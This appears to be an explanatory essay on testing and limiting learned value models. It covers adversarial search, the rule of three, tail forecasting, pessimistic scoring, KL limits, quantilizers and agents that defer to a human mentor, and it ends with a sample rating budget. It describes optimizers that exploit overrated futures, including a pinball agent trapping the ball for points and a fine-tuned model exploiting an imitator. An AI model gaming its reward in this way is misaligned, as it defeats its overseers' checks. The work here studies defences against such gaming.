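The next test is an adversarial search that was not used in training. It should start from a different language model than the training attackers did, and preferably a different team should run it.

When searches find no flaw, it is hard to say how likely they were to miss one. If each search had a 50% chance of finding a flaw that exists, five independent searches would all miss it about 3% of the time. But nobody knows the real chance, and searches that use similar language models aren't independent. A team could estimate the chance by training copies of the value model to overrate particular kinds of future, then counting how many of these planted flaws the searchers find without being told what to look for.

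Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search can also err by finding failures too rare to come up in practice. But a strong optimizer may still reach such failures in a value model.

### The rule of three

Statistical bounds give the team a number. If a fraction $p$ of futures are serious errors, the chance that $n$ random ones include none is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when

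$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If raters judge $n$ random futures and find no serious error, the team can be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors is below $3/n$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who reported no complications in a series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without complications may still have a complication rate of up to 3%.

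If raters judge 10,000 random futures without finding a serious error, the error rate is below 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. An optimizer that searches a billion futures could still encounter up to 300,000 serious errors at that rate, and one that scores highly is enough for the optimizer to go wrong. Raters would have to judge three billion futures to lower the limit on the error rate to one in a billion, which would take 25,000 working years at a minute each.

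The bound is much more useful when the sample consists of the optimizer's choices. If raters judge 10,000 plans that the finished system proposed and find no serious error, the bound applies to the system's proposals instead of to everything it searched. For a system that makes 1,000 choices a day, a bound of 3 in 10,000 means at most about one serious error every three days. A new optimizer, or a change in the situations it faces, requires a new sample.

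The limit of 3 in 10,000 also depends on the raters noticing the errors. It doubles to 6 if they miss half of them, and rises to about 4.7 if they find one error. Once the team retrains on the test futures, those futures no longer provide a limit for the new value model.

### Forecasting failures from the tail of a small sample

The rule of three counts every test as a pass or a fail. Near misses contain more information, and Jones and colleagues use them to forecast failures too rare to show up in a small test.

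They measure how likely each request to a language model is to produce a particular bad behavior. A request may lead to a refusal every time anyone tries it and still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing dangerous instructions. If that probability is $p$, they give the request the score $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$. Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores in a large sample should follow a straight line:

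$$\log\frac{1}{n}=a\,\psi_n+b$$

Here $\psi_n$ is the score that one request in $n$ exceeds. The method fits $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line.

The line means that each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies $-\log p$ by the same factor. Suppose $-\log p$ is 12 at the one-in-100 level and 8 at the one-in-1,000 level, so each step multiplies it by two-thirds:

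| Number of requests | $-\log p$ for the worst request | Chance that it produces the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 1 in 160,000 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 1 in 200 |
| 100,000 | 3.6 | 1 in 35 |

A team that tested 1,000 requests once each would probably see no failure, but the forecast warns of a fairly risky request among 100,000.

Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to make forecasts, which they checked against samples of up to 90,000. The forecast for the riskiest request was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast 90,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all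 the scores.

Its misses could be large, though. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the rest were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000.

The forecast assumes that the tail keeps its shape beyond the sample. If all ten of the highest scores come from plans that cause traffic accidents, the fitted line describes how accident risk grows. It contains no information about a separate failure, such as building a district of dolls, that appears in only one situation in a million. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for up to about a thousand times as many requests as the test used, always from the same source. They did not test a change in the kind of request, which a new optimizer would cause.

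The method also needs somebody to name the behavior and a way to detect it that takes little compute. In a more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests, so software had to check around a million answers. For value models, tail forecasting is therefore most useful for known dangers, since a detector that doesn't recognize dolls would count every plan to build them as safe.

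### Scoring unjudged futures pessimistically

None of these tests can rule out errors in how the model scores futures that nobody judged, so a team also has to decide how the system should treat those futures. One approach is to give each future a score at the low end of the range consistent with the judgments.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked this out for value functions that are weighted sums of known features. Let $\phi$ be a future's features, measured from some common reference future, and let $\hat\theta$ be the estimated weights. The pessimistic score is

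$$\hat\theta^{\top}\phi-f\sqrt{\phi^{\top}(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\phi}$$

The first term is the ordinary prediction. In the second term, $\Sigma$ records how much the judged pairs differed along each feature, $\lambda$ is a small constant, and $f$ sets the margin of error, which shrinks as judgments accumulate. The penalty is large for features that rarely differed within the judged pairs.

For example, suppose 99 of 100 comparisons change wildlife and one changes freedom, each by one unit. With $f=0.2$ and a negligible $\lambda$, the penalty is about 0.2 points for one unit of wildlife and 2 points for one unit of freedom. The system therefore picks a future with one more unit of wildlife and a predicted value of 2, which scores 1.8, over a future with one more unit of freedom and a predicted value of 3, which scores 1.

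Zhu and colleagues prove that the system falls short of the best future by at most an amount proportional to the penalty on that future. The same guarantee holds for any other future, using that future's penalty, so the system does nearly as well as the best future that the comparisons covered thoroughly. The judged futures therefore only have to cover something good, as Song and colleagues noted of pessimistic optimizers.

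Ordinary fitting has no such guarantee. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four options in which picking the option with the highest predicted score loses at least 0.1 points on average, however many comparisons there are. For example, suppose only one comparison includes the dolls, and they are truly one point worse than the clinic. They still have a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If they win, the best-fitting score for the dolls is as high as the model permits, and more comparisons of other futures won't lower it.

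The formula doesn't apply directly to a neural network whose features change during training. One substitute, from Dai and colleagues, is a value model that outputs both a score and a prediction of which words could come next in its training data. During reinforcement learning, any word that the prediction rules out gets the lowest possible value, while other words keep their normal value. The language model therefore learns to avoid responses that the value model can't assess.

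The experiments tested the proposed method on value models of three sizes, with a larger model in place of human raters. It reached the highest true value at all three sizes, while most of the five methods compared with it, including a KL penalty and ensembles, suffered from overoptimization. It also kept working at larger KL divergences than the KL penalty did, because a response can be far from what the original policy would write and still be well covered by the training data.

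The simulated rater was more consistent than people would be. Dai and colleagues also note that an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported response, in which case the method can't identify a safe choice.

### Limiting how far the optimizer moves

A KL limit keeps the system close to a reference policy, which is usually a model trained to imitate people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that the limit can constrain a system very little in novel situations.

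A model that imitates people can't predict with certainty how they would respond to something unprecedented, so it has to assign some probability to many things they would never do. Suppose it assigns a probability of one in a thousand to people following some simple plan from now on. A system that follows this plan forever diverges from the model by a total of at most log 1000, or about 6.9, however many actions the plan involves. A fairly strict limit on total divergence would therefore permit the plan even if it maximizes predicted value.

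More training data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. The proof concerns an ideal imitator that no computer could run, so Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned a real language model. The fine-tuned model exploited the imitator's tendency not to rule out simple behavior, with results they describe as bad but not catastrophic.

The choice of penalty also matters. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the average ratio between the new policy's probabilities and the reference policy's. Suppose the reference policy produces the dolls once in a million times, and the value model gives them 20 points and everything else 0. With a KL penalty of strength 1, the best policy multiplies each future's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$, so it builds the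 dolls 99.8% of the time. With a chi-squared penalty of the same strength, the factor grows only linearly with the score, so the best policy builds the dolls about 20 times in a million.

The method draws candidates from the reference policy and accepts each with a probability that depends on its score. In tests on school math problems, the accuracy of best-of-N selection rose and then fell as N grew, while the new method's accuracy leveled off. The designer still has to choose the strength of the penalty, and the best choice depends on the value model's accuracy.

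Huang and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such method can guarantee. Let $\varepsilon$ be the value model's typical error on the reference policy's futures, and let $C$ be the average ratio for the policy the system is trying to match. Then no method can guarantee a loss below

$$\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$$

If the best future comes up once in 10,000 times, $C$ is 10,000. With scores from 0 to 1 and a typical error of only 0.01, the system may have to give up 0.25, a quarter of the scale.

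### Choosing at random from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), makes the limit explicit by turning satisficing into a precise rule. The designer picks a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, each with its usual probability. The system ranks the actions by predicted value and picks at random from the top fraction $q$.

A top-$q$ quantilizer makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so its expected harm is at most $1/q$ times the base distribution's. The limit is 10 times for the top 10% and 100 times for the top 1%. If people would propose the dolls once in a million, a top-1% quantilizer builds them at most once in 10,000, no matter how highly the value model scores them.

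Best-of-100 selection has the same 100-fold limit, but Taylor showed that no method with that limit achieves a higher predicted value than the quantilizer. If predictions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the top 1% averages 2.67 points above the mean, compared with 2.51 for best-of-100.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the guarantee in a form that helps with choosing $q$. Suppose the predicted value can be too high but never too low, and the base distribution's average hidden loss is at most $k$. Then the quantilizer's average true value is at least its average predicted value minus $k/q$. With the same bell curve, a mean of 0 and $k=0.01$:

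| Choice | Average predicted value | Largest hidden loss | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the base distribution | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| Top 3% | 2.27 | 0.33 | 1.93 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

This gives the designer a definite point at which to stop optimizing, if someone can estimate $k$. The guarantee fails if predictions can be too low without limit as well as too high, because a large hidden benefit in the base distribution could then offset a large hidden loss.

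Carey tested the idea on three games with misleading scores. In one, a pinball player could collect points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers outperformed full optimization in all three. But only one quantilizer, a top-1% quantilizer in a game about a hopping robot, did much better than imitating people. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

Repeated choices weaken the bound, as MIRI acknowledges. If a harmful plan needs three unusual steps, and the system picks each from the top 1%, the plan can become up to a million times as likely as it would be if people chose the steps.

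The rule of three also works well with a quantilizer, because raters can test the same set of futures the system will choose from. If they judge 3,000 random futures from the top 1% and find no serious error, the quantilizer's rate of serious errors is below one in a thousand with 95% confidence. Getting those 3,000 futures requires scoring 300,000 candidates, which takes only computing time.

### Asking before an unfamiliar choice

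A system can also stop and hand the decision to a person. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an ideal agent that does this:

1. It gives a probability to every model in a large set of models of the world, and updates these as it observes more.
2. It takes the most probable models until they cover a share $\beta$ of the total probability.
3. It finds the plan with the best worst-case result among those models.
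4. It hands the decision to a human mentor if even the best plan has a worst-case value of zero. It may also do so if the mentor seems likely to achieve much more.

Suppose four models have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%. The first three predict that a new kind of district will do well, and the fourth predicts zero reward forever. With $\beta=0.95$, the first three models are enough, so the agent may build the district. With $\beta=0.99$ it has to include the fourth, and building the district has a worst-case value of zero.

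Cohen and Hutter prove that such an agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before, unless the mentor causes it first. The proof imagines a model that matches the true world until the event $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until $E$ happens, no observation can count against this model relative to the truth. If $w_E$ is its initial probability, the chance that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

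$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

If $w_E$ is one in a thousand, a $\beta$ of 0.99999 keeps the risk below 1%. Events that take more information to describe usually start with a lower $w_E$, so guarding against them requires more caution. But nobody has to describe the event in advance or even recognize it when it happens.

The agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it queries the mentor falls toward zero. It can also do better than the mentor, as in one example where the mentor flips a coin to choose heads or tails, although heads gives twice the reward. The agent learns to pick heads more than half the time.

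No computer could run this agent in general. The results about performance and asking hold only in the long run, with no bound on how long that is, and they require the true world to be among the agent's models. Cohen and colleagues suggest a KL limit whose reference policy is an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. In theory, this would fix the problem with novel situations, but they had no practical version to test.

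In Cohen and Hutter's design, the mentor also differs from a rater by choosing the action instead of approving the agent's plan. They note that people might never stumble into a disaster themselves and still fail to recognize a plan that leads to one. A team that pauses to ask a rater whether a plan is acceptable therefore doesn't get the same protection.

Asking only about unfamiliar choices takes much less time than reviewing everything. If a system makes 1,000 choices a day and flags 1% as unfamiliar, reviewing the flagged choices at ten minutes each takes 100 minutes a day, compared with 167 hours for all of them.

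### Good futures lost and bad ones missed

Cohen and Hutter's agent would avoid causing a first cure for a disease as well as a first catastrophe, because both are unprecedented, and a pessimistic score penalizes both. If people would propose a brilliant project once in a million times, the top-1% quantilizer will build it as rarely as it builds the dolls. Asking a rater gives up the least, because a good answer can make an unfamiliar future available after ten minutes of work, but it helps only if the rater can judge that future.

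These methods also need a way to tell which futures are unfamiliar, and a bad future can pass as a familiar one:

| Method | What it treats as unfamiliar | How the dolls could pass as familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic scoring | Features that few comparisons varied | No feature records whether the figures feel anything |
| Behavior-supported regularization | Words that could not come next in the training data | The plan describes a cheerful district in ordinary words |
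| KL limits and quantilizers | Futures that the reference policy or base distribution rarely produces | People often propose cheerful districts, and the plan doesn't mention who lives there |
| Cohen and Hutter's agent | Events that have never happened | None of its models distinguishes people from dolls |

To test whether the system can detect unfamiliar futures, a team can use the kinds of future that the team held out of training. If the team removed every future with dolls, the system should flag those futures as unfamiliar. It fails the test if it scores them confidently, even if the scores are correct.

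### An illustrative budget of 10,000 queries

The following split is an illustration, and no experiment has shown it to be the best. At ten minutes a query, one rater would need about ten months to complete it.

| Use | Queries | Reason for the share |
|---|---|---|
| Initial spread | 2,000 | In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, value models with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance |
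| Uncertainty | 2,000 | Savings over random choice have ranged from none to about tenfold, so this deserves a moderate share |
| Adversarial search | 3,000 | An optimizer will look for overrated futures, and random queries rarely find them |
| Reserved test set | 3,000 | The rule of three needs thousands of fresh judgments to give a useful limit |

The initial spread would include a covering array, futures from several generators, and futures the designers already worry about. Before using the second share of 2,000 queries, the team should check whether disagreement among its value models predicts their errors. If it doesn't, those queries would be more useful in the adversarial search.

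Of the 3,000 search queries, 1,000 could go to examples from trained attackers, since Bukharin and colleagues found that using more than 1,000 made the final system worse. The other 2,000 could go to the optimizer's own choices, in ten rounds of 200 with retraining after each round.

The test set has three parts of 1,000 queries each. One consists of ordinary random comparisons, which measure accuracy to within two or three percentage points. The other two consist of the finished system's own choices. The team collects the second of these only if the first reveals a serious error, because it then needs fresh judgments to test the corrected system. If raters find no serious error in one of these parts, the team can put an upper limit of 0.3% on the rate of serious errors. But allowing a second attempt gives a system with a 0.3% error rate nearly a 10% chance of passing, up from 5%.

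A smaller test set would leave more queries for training but give a weaker limit, 3% with 100 choices instead of 0.3% with 1,000. Even at 0.3%, a system that makes 1,000 choices a day could average up to three serious errors a day, so a person should still review any choice that can't be undone.
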